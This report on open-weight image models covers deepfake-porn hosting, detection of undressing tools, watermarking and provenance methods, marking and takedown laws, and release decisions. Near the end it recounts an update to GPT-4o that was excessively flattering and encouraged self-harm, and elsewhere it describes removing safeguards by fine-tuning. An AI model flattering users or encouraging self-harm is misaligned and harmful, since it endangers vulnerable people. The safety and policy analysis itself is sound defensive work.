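In May 2025, Civitai extended its ban on sexual deepfakes to all models of real people. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn, authorities stepping in* reports that Civitai's payment processor suspended service to the site at around the same time. Old requests for deepfakes stayed online. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models.

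Some users then uploaded the deleted models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model". Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent. When journalists sent the company a list of models in July 2025, it removed only some of them and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

A site can find such files without relying on names. Researchers had a list of the deleted models with a hash for each, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and a host could check new uploads against it. This catches only exact copies, because any change to the file changes the hash. Wagner and Cetinic found that many LoRA files also contain the captions used in training, which a program can search for names or abusive terms. If the uploader deletes the captions, the host needs methods that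 examine the weights, like the probing technique described earlier.

After the 2026 investigation, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards, but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain those limits and say how many Spaces it had removed. In France, the high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police and the media regulator, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

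AI Forensics answered the technical objection in August with a working prototype, described in Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*. The system sends a test photograph to a Space and checks the result for sexual content and a face that matches the original. Bouchaud and Faddoul explain that a nudity detector alone isn't enough, because the picture also has to show the person in the uploaded photograph. The system found several Spaces that could undress people in photographs.

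Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% used Gradio, a common framework that usually lets a program send requests automatically, so most Spaces can be tested this way. The method can miss sexualised pictures in which the person stays dressed, and it can't detect a celebrity's face when the user uploads no photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul don't give error rates. Testing each Space is a much smaller job than scanning every picture the Spaces produce, so Hugging Face could do a good deal even if its objection is correct.

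### Takedown duties

The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. It makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have also had to provide a way to report such images. After a valid request from the person depicted, or from someone acting for them, the service must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

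The removal duty applies to images. It could cover a sample picture on a LoRA's download page, but it probably doesn't cover the LoRA file itself, even if people use the file almost entirely to make images that the duty covers. A site that removes the picture and leaves the file may have met its duty while people continue to make new pictures with the file.

Removal also comes late. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. More than a month after the authorities seized one large deepfake site, Google still returned 47 results from it. Shultz argues that takedown laws can't stop people from making these images, which they often do with downloaded tools.

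Exposure was no lower in countries with specific deepfake laws. This is weak evidence that such laws fail, since many are recent and a politician's pictures can appear on a site in any country.

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, but the Council of the EU had not yet adopted it when Bouchaud and Semenzin published their report in July. The rule on safeguards could affect general image editors not designed to undress people, so developers should confirm whether it is in force before offering one in the EU.

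## Marking generated images and tracing their origin

Filters can do little about a generated picture that is already circulating, but people may still want to know where it came from. They need different evidence to determine whether an AI model made it, which model that was, and who used the model.

If a program marks every picture it generates, finding the mark shows that the picture came from AI. If each model has its own mark, the mark also identifies the model. Identifying the person who generated the picture is harder, because somebody has to record which account made each picture or give each user a separate mark. A company can do this on its own service, but nobody keeps such records when people run a downloaded model at home.

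The absence of a mark shows very little about where a picture came from. The picture may be a photograph, come from a model that adds no marks, or have lost its mark after it was generated.

### Signed metadata

The main open standard for recording a picture's origin comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The standard stores signed metadata in the picture's file.

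1. The program that generates the picture writes a manifest, a short record of facts such as the program's name, the time and the use of AI.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate, which links the matching public key to the signer's name.
4. To check the picture later, another program recalculates the hash, verifies the signature with the public key, and confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.

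If someone alters the picture after it is signed, the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard can add a second manifest that refers to the first, so the file keeps its history.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the picture hasn't changed since, but the signer may have signed a false record. The signer is usually a company, not the person who typed the prompt.

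The manifest is stored beside the pixels in the file, so it is easy to lose. Many platforms resize or recompress uploaded pictures and save only the pixels, which deletes the manifest even if nobody meant to hide anything. Taking a screenshot has the same effect. One remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online database and put a watermark in the picture that links to that copy.

Black Forest Labs adds provenance metadata to pictures from its hosted services. In its open-weight repositories, it only links to C2PA to help other developers add the metadata themselves. The company could not reasonably include its own signing key, because anyone who downloaded it could sign any picture in the company's name.

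### Watermarks in the picture itself

An invisible watermark consists of small changes to the pixels, so it can remain after a platform deletes the metadata. A program can add it after generation, place it in the starting noise, or produce it with a specially trained image decoder.

*The Stable Signature* (2023) uses the first approach as a step towards the last. It begins by training two networks together. An encoder takes a finished picture $x$ and a message of, say, 48 bits, and produces a faint pattern $\delta$. The marked picture is

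$x_w = x + \alpha\,\delta$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mark. The program then crops, compresses or otherwise alters the marked picture, and an extractor network tries to read the message. Training rewards correct reading after these alterations, so the networks learn patterns that survive them. A service could stop at this point and run the encoder on every picture it generates.

*The Stable Signature* goes on to train the mark into the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that turns the finished latent into a picture. The developer picks one fixed message as the model's signature. For each training example, the original decoder and the new one both turn the same latent into a picture. The new decoder's loss has two parts:

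$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{message}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$

The first part is large if the extractor reads the wrong bits, and the second is large if the new picture looks different from the original decoder's. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that training takes 100 steps on fewer than 500 images, or about a minute on one GPU. This is fast enough that a developer could give every business customer a copy with its own signature.

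Gaussian Shading, a method from 2024, hides the mark in the starting noise. For Stable Diffusion, it copies a 256-bit message 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 values in the latent, and encrypts the result so that it looks random. It then draws a positive noise value for each 1 and a negative one for each 0. To read the mark, a detector runs the denoising steps in reverse to estimate the starting noise, decrypts the signs, and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. Even if it recovers only 70% of the signs, the vote gives the right bit more than 99.9% of the time.

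*MOLM* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that changing the starting noise lowers image quality. In theory, Gaussian Shading avoids this if it uses a fresh key for each picture, because the noise values then still follow the usual bell curve. With one fixed key, each position in the latent has the same sign every time. Two starting noises then have a correlation of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, instead of zero, so pictures from the same prompt would probably become more alike. A developer who uses this kind of mark should run the variety test with it switched on.

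Some tracing methods need no added mark. *GaussMarker* (2025) includes one, LatentTracer, in its comparison. LatentTracer searches for a latent that the model's decoder would turn into the picture, and a very close match suggests that this decoder made it. The comparison tested whether the method could distinguish one version of Stable Diffusion from another, not whether it could distinguish generated pictures from photographs. LatentTracer probably can't distinguish a model from a fine-tuned version that uses the same decoder.

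### How many matching bits are enough

A detector may misread some bits of a picture that someone has compressed or cropped, so it has to accept a partial match. Suppose it reports a match when at least 41 of 48 bits agree with the model's signature. If each bit of an unmarked picture agrees by chance half the time, the probability of a false match is

$\sum_{k=41}^{48} \binom{48}{k}\left(\dfrac{1}{2}\right)^{48} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-7}$

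or about 3 in 10 million. That sounds negligible, but a platform that checks a billion unmarked pictures would still get about 312 false matches. A stricter threshold reduces them and misses more marked pictures. The last column of the table assumes that compression leaves each bit of a marked picture with a 90% chance of being right.

| Bits that must match | False matches per billion unmarked pictures | Marked pictures found |
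|---|---|---|
| 41 | 312 | 90% |
| 42 | 50 | 80% |
| 43 | 7 | 65% |
| 44 | 0.8 | 47% |

For labelling, 41 is a reasonable choice. If 10 million of the billion pictures carried the mark, the detector would find about 9 million of them, and more than 99.99% of its matches would be correct. But a platform that closed accounts because of a match would punish some people for posting real photographs.

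False matches become more common as the platform checks for more signatures. Checking a billion pictures against the signatures of 1,000 models would produce about 312,000 false matches. If a service gave each of a million users a separate 48-bit signature, about 27% of unmarked pictures would match at least one user. Tracing individual users therefore requires a longer signature or a much stricter threshold.

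The arithmetic also assumes that the bits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. *The Stable Signature* found that its extractor's output bits for unmarked pictures were correlated and highly biased, which can make false matches far more common than the formula predicts. The researchers adjusted the extractor to correct this, but a platform should still count the matches in a large set of real photographs. If it finds none in 10 million, the 95% upper bound on the false-match rate is 3 in 10 million.

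### Marks in downloaded models

Signed metadata, watermarks added after generation and marks in the starting noise all depend on the program that runs the model. A user who runs the same weights with a different program gets unmarked pictures.

A mark built into the decoder is distributed with the model's weights. Fine-tuning usually changes only the denoising network, so the decoder should keep adding the mark to images. The same is true when a LoRA is used, or when a distilled student keeps its teacher's decoder. A user can still remove the mark, deliberately or not, by retraining or replacing the decoder.

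Developers can also train a mark into the denoising network. *AngelFingerprint* (2026), a method for image-editing models, stores its mark in a LoRA and merges that LoRA into the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 3. Such a mark is harder to separate from the model, but fine-tuning and distillation may alter the weights that carry it. A distilled student would carry the mark only if it learned it from its teacher's pictures. Developers should therefore test for the mark after every later stage of training.

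Recent tests suggest that some marks withstand ordinary changes to the weights quite well. *LoRAGuard* (2025) marked LoRAs for Stable Diffusion, and the mark remained reliable after they were fine-tuned on about ten images. Detection also stayed close to 100% when the researchers zeroed up to 90% of the LoRA's parameters, although the images became noticeably worse.

*Beyond Semantic Prompts* (November 2026) watermarked a full model and merged it with up to four public style LoRAs. Both of its measures of the watermark stayed above 90%. The paper also tested pruning and seven numerical formats, some of which store each weight in 4 or 8 bits. A company might make these changes to compress or adapt its own model, whereas *LoRAGuard* tested changes that someone might make to weaken or remove the watermark.

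Other tests altered the pictures instead of the weights. *LoRA-Key* (2026) applied eight common distortions to pictures from marked LoRAs. The detector still read an average of 97.85% of the bits correctly for LoRAs that teach a subject and 99.71% for those that teach a style. The lower figure would mean about one wrong bit in a 48-bit message. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) compared seven methods and found that marks added after generation became much less reliable after ordinary processing such as compression or blurring. Marks added during the diffusion process stayed more reliable but reduced image quality substantially.

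A mark should also leave the model useful for fine-tuning. *Cert-LAS* (2026) shows example pictures from a marked Stable Diffusion 1.4 that learned new subjects normally with three popular methods. A model can still lose its mark when fine-tuning works normally, so the mark's survival has to be tested separately.

*AngelFingerprint* describes the most relevant test for an open release. The test simulates a user who doesn't know about the mark and trains a new LoRA on a few personal pictures, starting from the marked model. Many users of an open model would do much the same. The test doesn't cover people who know about the mark and want to remove it.

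Several of these methods are meant to prove ownership, for instance when a company uses an artist's LoRA without permission. They identify which model made a picture. The model's owner benefits from keeping the mark, but someone who makes abusive pictures has a strong incentive to remove it.

### Removal, forgery and harm

People can remove or forge any of these marks with enough effort. Forgery may be the more serious problem for evidence. A false mark can make a real photograph look generated, which helps someone who wants to dismiss it. It can also make an abusive picture appear to come from a model that didn't produce it. Open weights make forgery easier because everyone who downloads the model also gets whatever part produces the mark. A match is therefore useful evidence, but it shouldn't decide a serious case alone.

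Even a perfect mark doesn't stop anyone from making an abusive picture or undo the harm to the person shown. If someone shares a sexual image of a classmate, labelling it as AI-generated may spare her from having to prove that it is fake, but her classmates will still have seen it. Provenance can help a platform find copies or an investigator identify the tool, but removing the picture depends on the takedown duties described earlier.

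EU law also treats preventing abuse separately from marking. The ban on image generators without reasonable safeguards against non-consensual intimate images, described earlier, has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers CSAM. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which introduced the ban, gives examples of safeguards that include cleaning the training data, refusal training and content filters, but not marks. The European Commission (2026) adds in its guidelines that meeting the marking duty doesn't make a system or its output lawful.

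### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

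A complete system that generates images, such as an app, has to mark them even if it is free and open-source. However, the Commission's guidelines treat a model that isn't itself an AI system as a component, which falls outside this duty. They only encourage the developers of such models to build in marks. It is less clear how the rule applies to weights released with a ready-to-run interface, so a developer planning such a release would benefit from legal advice.

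A company that builds on an open model can become responsible itself. If it modifies someone else's image-generation system, for example by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider of the new system.

The Act separately requires deployers (those who use a system under their own authority) to label deepfakes, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. The guidelines give deepfakes that individuals spread on social media as an example of exempt use, though other laws may still apply to such deepfakes.

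The Commission published the guidelines on 20 July 2026. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), it said they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The translations are on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November. The legal duty doesn't depend on the guidelines.

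The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to comply. Signatories should generally put at least two marks on each picture (signed metadata and an invisible watermark) and provide a free way to check for them. The code also encourages them to add more detailed information about a picture's origin, which IPTC, a standards body for the news media, interprets as C2PA metadata and a related standard. Signatories may also keep logs of generated pictures, but logs alone aren't enough.

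The Code makes several allowances for open models:

- Signatories normally have to keep their signing keys secret, but there is an exception where this isn't possible, such as when a model runs on a user's own computer.
- The Code encourages model developers to build watermarks into their models but doesn't require it.
- Other signatories have to prohibit users from removing metadata marks. For open-source releases, it is enough to mention the practice in the documentation.

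The first draft went further and suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025).

The final Code came out on 10 June 2026. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories of the section for providers, including Black Forest Labs and Microsoft. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Stability AI, which have released open image models, are not on the list. The law may still apply to them, in which case they will have to show that their own methods are adequate.

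### California and China

The California AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, after an amendment postponed it from 1 January (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). It covers the creators of generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that these creators must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool.

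The user threshold is hard to apply to a developer who only publishes weights, since nobody counts the people who run them at home. The Act also requires a covered provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of finding that the licensee has removed the system's ability to add disclosures, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*. Like other licence terms, revocation works mainly against businesses the developer can identify.

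The next stage of the law could affect open models more, because the amendment also covers sites that let Californians download the source code or weights of a generative AI system. Their duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. Sites such as Hugging Face will then probably have to consider whether the image models they host add disclosures. Large online platforms will have to detect standard provenance data and show it to users instead of removing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). That would address the most common way C2PA metadata disappears.

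China's rules are older. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 7 March 2025, and it took effect on 1 September that year. The rules require explicit labels that people can see or hear, and implicit labels in the file's data. ETO AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* provides an English translation. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, accompanies the rules. Services that distribute content must also check for AI labels, and the rules prohibit tampering with them.

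These duties fall on online services, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025), so a company that runs an open model as a public service in China has to label its pictures. It is less clear whether a developer who only publishes weights has any duty. This matters well beyond China because many of the leading open image models come from Chinese companies.

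## Deciding on a release and acting after it

Testing may show that people prefer a checkpoint to the base model, but that it is less safe, copies more training images or has lost variety. The decision to release it or not is easier to defend if the developer wrote down the limits it would accept before anyone saw the results. Once a team knows that people love a checkpoint's pictures, it can easily find reasons to accept a high rate of unsafe images.

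### Setting the limits

A limit should be the largest change that the developer will accept, and a checkpoint should pass only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies below that limit. Testing too few prompts then gives a wide interval, and the checkpoint fails. "No significant rise in the unsafe rate" is a poor rule because a small test rarely finds a significant rise. With 200 prompts per checkpoint, a rise from 12% to 17% could easily be chance, so the checkpoint would pass under that rule.

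Each candidate needs a comparison with its own base model, to show what post-training did, and one with open models already available, to show what the release would change for the public. A candidate can do well on the first and badly on the second if its base model was unsafe. Some failures, such as a sexual picture of a real person in response to a harmless prompt, should rule out a release whatever the comparisons show.

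The developer has to repeat every test after the last training step. According to Black Forest Labs' model card *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, outside testers examined the proposed release checkpoints of the smaller FLUX.2 models again after the final safety tuning. A single release can also contain several sets of weights. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a base model, a distilled model and builds in three compact number formats. Storing weights in a compact format can change the pictures even though it isn't training, so those files need at least a shorter test.

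### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has a base model and two post-trained candidates, A and B. It tests each on the same 5,000 prompts, checks 1,000 training images for copying, and calculates Vendi scores from 100 pictures per prompt on a separate set of prompts. People also compare each candidate's pictures with the base model's.

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Base | A | B |
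|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | Rise of less than 1 point | 12% | 19% | 11% |
| Certified copies | None | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Vendi score | At least 3.8 (three quarters of the base) | 5.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Preferred to the base model | No limit | – | 68% | 57% |

Candidate A fails all three limits. Its unsafe rate rose by 7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.6 to 8.4. Candidate B's rate fell by 1 point, with an interval from −2.3 to 0.3, so B passes even if its true rate rose slightly. The developer sets no limit for human preference because it uses preference only to choose between candidates that pass.

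If the developer had instead scored every measure from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores, the base model would have received 50 for preference, since it would tie with itself.

| Score out of 100 | Base | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 50 | 68 | 57 |
| Pictures not judged unsafe | 88 | 81 | 89 |
| Images not certified as copied | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Vendi score, out of a possible 100 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
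| Average | 60.8 | 62.9 | 62.5 |

A now comes first. Its three copies lower its score on one measure by only 0.3 points, and losing nearly half its variety lowers its score by 2.3, while its lead in preference over the base model adds 18. If the developer expressed variety as a percentage of the base model's Vendi score instead, the averages would be 84.5 for the base, 75.9 for A and 81.6 for B, and A would come last even though the models had not changed. An average also lets attractive images make up for a copied portrait of someone, which is hard to justify to that person.

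The developer could try to repair A, for instance by stopping the reward training earlier. The repaired version would be a new candidate and would need to be tested again in full, preferably with new prompts. A checkpoint whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, but with ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is 22%.

### What B still needs

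B has passed, but the developer doesn't yet know enough to release it, because the overall unsafe rate can fall even if one serious category gets worse. If a tenth of the prompts concern nudity, B's failure rate on them could have risen from 4% to 10% while its overall rate still fell to 11%, as long as its rate on the other prompts fell by about 2 points. The developer also needs results by category, separate results for ordinary prompts, and a hand-checked sample of the judge's decisions.

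The audit for copies may also have been too small. Certifying three copies among 1,000 images takes at least 6,666 controls. If the developer used that number, the audit could not have certified just one or two copies, so B may still have one or two. Certifying a single copy would take 19,999. The audit should also use each image's highest similarity score, not just the median.

B has lost a fifth of its variety, which the developer had decided in advance to accept. The developer still has to check whether the loss is mainly in the apparent age, gender or skin tone of the people in B's images.

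The developer probably can't test directly whether B can produce CSAM. According to Tech Policy Press, the child-safety charity Thorn suggests treating any model that can draw both children and nude adults as capable of producing it. Nearly every general image model can draw children, so in practice the developer can do most by reducing what B has learned about adult nudity. B may well fail this strict standard.

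The largest gap concerns what happens after other people train the weights further. The developer should fine-tune B on a few harmless datasets and repeat the safety test, then have a specialist try to remove the safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious. The developer should therefore record how many images and how much computing and skill the removal took.

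They also recommend staged release, in which a developer gives people partial access before publishing the weights. For a few months, the developer could run B on its own servers, where it can see what people ask for and switch the model off if necessary. A developer can also stop at that stage or license the weights to selected companies. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026), Black Forest Labs offers its newest image model through its hosted service and invites companies to license FLUX weights.

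### Marginal risk

Many developers would compare B with the models people can already download to estimate its marginal risk, which is the harm its release would add. Black Forest Labs had its outside testers run the same attacks on rival open models, partly to assess marginal risk.

The case for releasing B on these grounds can be quite strong. Keeping B private won't stop a determined abuser, who can use an older model and a LoRA. If B is safer than the popular alternatives and produces better images, some people will switch to it and companies will build products on it, which could reduce the total number of unsafe images.

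Whether it does depends on who uses B. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people each ask an existing model for one unsafe picture and that it complies 14% of the time, producing 140,000 pictures. After B's release, 400,000 of them switch to B, which complies 11% of the time. Another 200,000 people who had never used an image model try the same thing because B is easy to run. The total is now

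$600{,}000 \times 0.14 + 600{,}000 \times 0.11 = 150{,}000$

B is safer than the model it replaced, but the number of unsafe pictures has gone up. In this example, the release does more harm than good if it brings in more than about 27 new users for every 100 who switch. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for a real release. The ratio could be high for models that run on ordinary computers, and Black Forest Labs says one build of FLUX 3 Image Klein needs as little as 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

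Unsafe rates also don't measure how convincing the pictures are. Two models may undress people equally often, but the one that keeps the face recognisable can do more damage.

Critics of the marginal-risk argument object that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every developer accepted an unsafe rate one tenth higher than that of the least safe model available, eight releases would take the rate from 12% to about 26%. Each developer could truthfully say that its model had added little. Defenders can reply that withholding one model doesn't lower the baseline, because the others are still online. They would be right about a single decision, but the release also affects the next developer's comparison.

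Developers can largely avoid this problem by choosing a baseline that can't drift upwards. They can compare a candidate with the safest available model of similar quality, or with a fixed model from a stated date, and keep an absolute limit as well.

Low marginal risk is a particularly poor excuse for releasing a model that can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because it may only mean that the existing risk is already very large. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who has written on the risks of open models, told Tech Brew (2024) that these are largely the only two risks with mounting evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first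 half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### How Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs gave the five open FLUX.2 models two different licences.

| Version | Parameters | Released | Licence | Filters or manual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 32 billion | 25 November 2025 | Non-commercial | Required |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B and 9B Base | 9 billion | 15 January 2026 | Non-commercial | Required |
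| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B and 4B Base | 4 billion | 15 January 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Encouraged |

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* lets users choose between running filters and reviewing pictures before they share them. It forbids making CSAM or NCII, and the same restrictions apply to any fine-tuned version. The licence ends automatically if the user breaks its terms, and the company can end it at any time by giving notice. In either case, the user must stop using and sharing the model.

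Apache 2.0 does not restrict how a model is used. The card for the 4B base model lists forbidden uses, including non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but also states that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence. The list therefore has little contractual force, and the main legal deterrent to misuse is criminal law.

This arrangement makes some sense, since the [klein] models failed least often in the outside tests. But those tests didn't cover fine-tuned versions, and Black Forest Labs advertises the 4B base model, which has the most permissive licence, as ideal for fine-tuning and LoRA training. The model's Hugging Face page shows 229,349 downloads in one month.

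Black Forest Labs says that after release it monitors misuse on its own services and among developers who use the open models. It may ban offenders, and it runs an email address for safety reports. According to the card, the company also has reporting relationships with the IWF and its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The company's account of these measures doesn't include how many takedown requests it has sent or how many succeeded, so outsiders can't tell how well the monitoring works.

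### What developers disclose

Developers disclose much less about copying and variety than about misuse. The card for the 4B base model describes several rounds of testing for CSAM and NCII, but doesn't mention memorised images. Its only claim about variety is that the base model's output is more diverse than that of the distilled models, and it gives no measurement.

Krea's release is more informative about variety because anyone can compare the weights from before and after post-training. Krea's account of misuse is less specific than Black Forest Labs'. Krea and MOSI.AI both report removing duplicates from their training data, which is a precaution against copying but doesn't show how many images the finished models copy.

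Laws on training data don't fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers FLUX 3 and reports more than a billion training images, with deduplication and safety filtering. The official form covers the data but not what the model reproduces. A California law also requires a disclosure, which Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* provides in three short paragraphs.

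According to the EU summary, FLUX 3's training data included images generated by FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. This could pass the earlier models' limited variety on to later ones, though the company says it used output from its internal models selectively. A before-and-after measurement of variety would show whether the limitation carried over.

A useful release report would give the unsafe rate, number of certified copies and Vendi score for both the base and final models, along with the prompts, judges and settings used to measure them. A developer who has properly decided whether to release the model already has these numbers.

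### Offences and duties for suppliers

Most laws on sexual deepfakes apply to the people who make or share the pictures. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes such offences in several countries, including South Korea, where creating sexual deepfakes carries a maximum of seven years in prison. Britain has also made it an offence to supply tools for making them.

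Since 29 June, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has made it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for creating fake intimate pictures of people. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service. It is covered if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the supplier was providing it for that use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Directors and managers are also liable if they agreed to the offence or knowingly allowed it.

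A general image model probably doesn't meet this test merely because someone could misuse it, but a LoRA that its maker advertises with sample pictures of undressed people very likely does. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as an image editor that readily undresses people but whose developer never mentions it. The Home Office published guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, on 15 October 2026.

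A supplier has a defence if it can prove it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. The developer's test results, training records and release decision could become evidence. It is unclear whether a court would count a filter that users can delete as a reasonable step, though safeguards in the weights would presumably help the defence more.

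A website that hosts other people's models doesn't commit the offence by storing a generator it didn't know about, provided it promptly removes the file or blocks access once it finds out.

The same Act makes it a separate offence to make, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted" for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A person who possesses or supplies such a thing has a defence if they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it, but this defence doesn't cover making one. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, so suppliers should check its current status.

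The EU ban on image generators without reasonable safeguards has applied since 2 December 2026. Developers also have to consider the marking duties, and hosting sites have to consider the takedown duties.

### After the release

A developer that finds a serious fault can publish a corrected version, remove the old one from its official page and tell every licensee it can identify. It should give the new version a different name and state what changed, so that people can tell which one they have. The corrected version needs the full set of tests, since a hurried safety fix could reduce variety or make the model copy training images again.

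Many users will probably keep the old version. Their LoRAs may work less well on the new weights, and people who liked the fault have no reason to update. Companies that built on the model may not hear about the correction, particularly if they downloaded a modified copy from someone else.

The developer can get some of those copies taken down by asking model-sharing sites to remove the faulty checkpoint and sending them the file hashes, which identify exact copies. Under a licence like the one for FLUX.2 [dev], it can also end a user's right to run the model. Apache 2.0 gives the developer no comparable right over users who comply with the licence, so it would have to rely on the site's rules or the law.

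The developer needs a way for people to report faults. A report should identify the checkpoint, the program, the settings and any LoRA, so that the developer can tell whether the fault comes from the released weights or from someone else's changes. The developer shouldn't ask anyone to send suspected CSAM, because possessing or sending it can be a crime. Such reports should go to the IWF or another authorised organisation. It also helps to decide in advance which findings would lead to a warning, a corrected version or withdrawal, for the same reason that it helps to set release limits early.

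None of this recalls the copies that people already have. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI language models. When testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Black Forest Labs can't recall FLUX.2 either. It now lists the model as the previous generation but still offers the weights, and at least one other Hugging Face account has a repository named after the 9B model.
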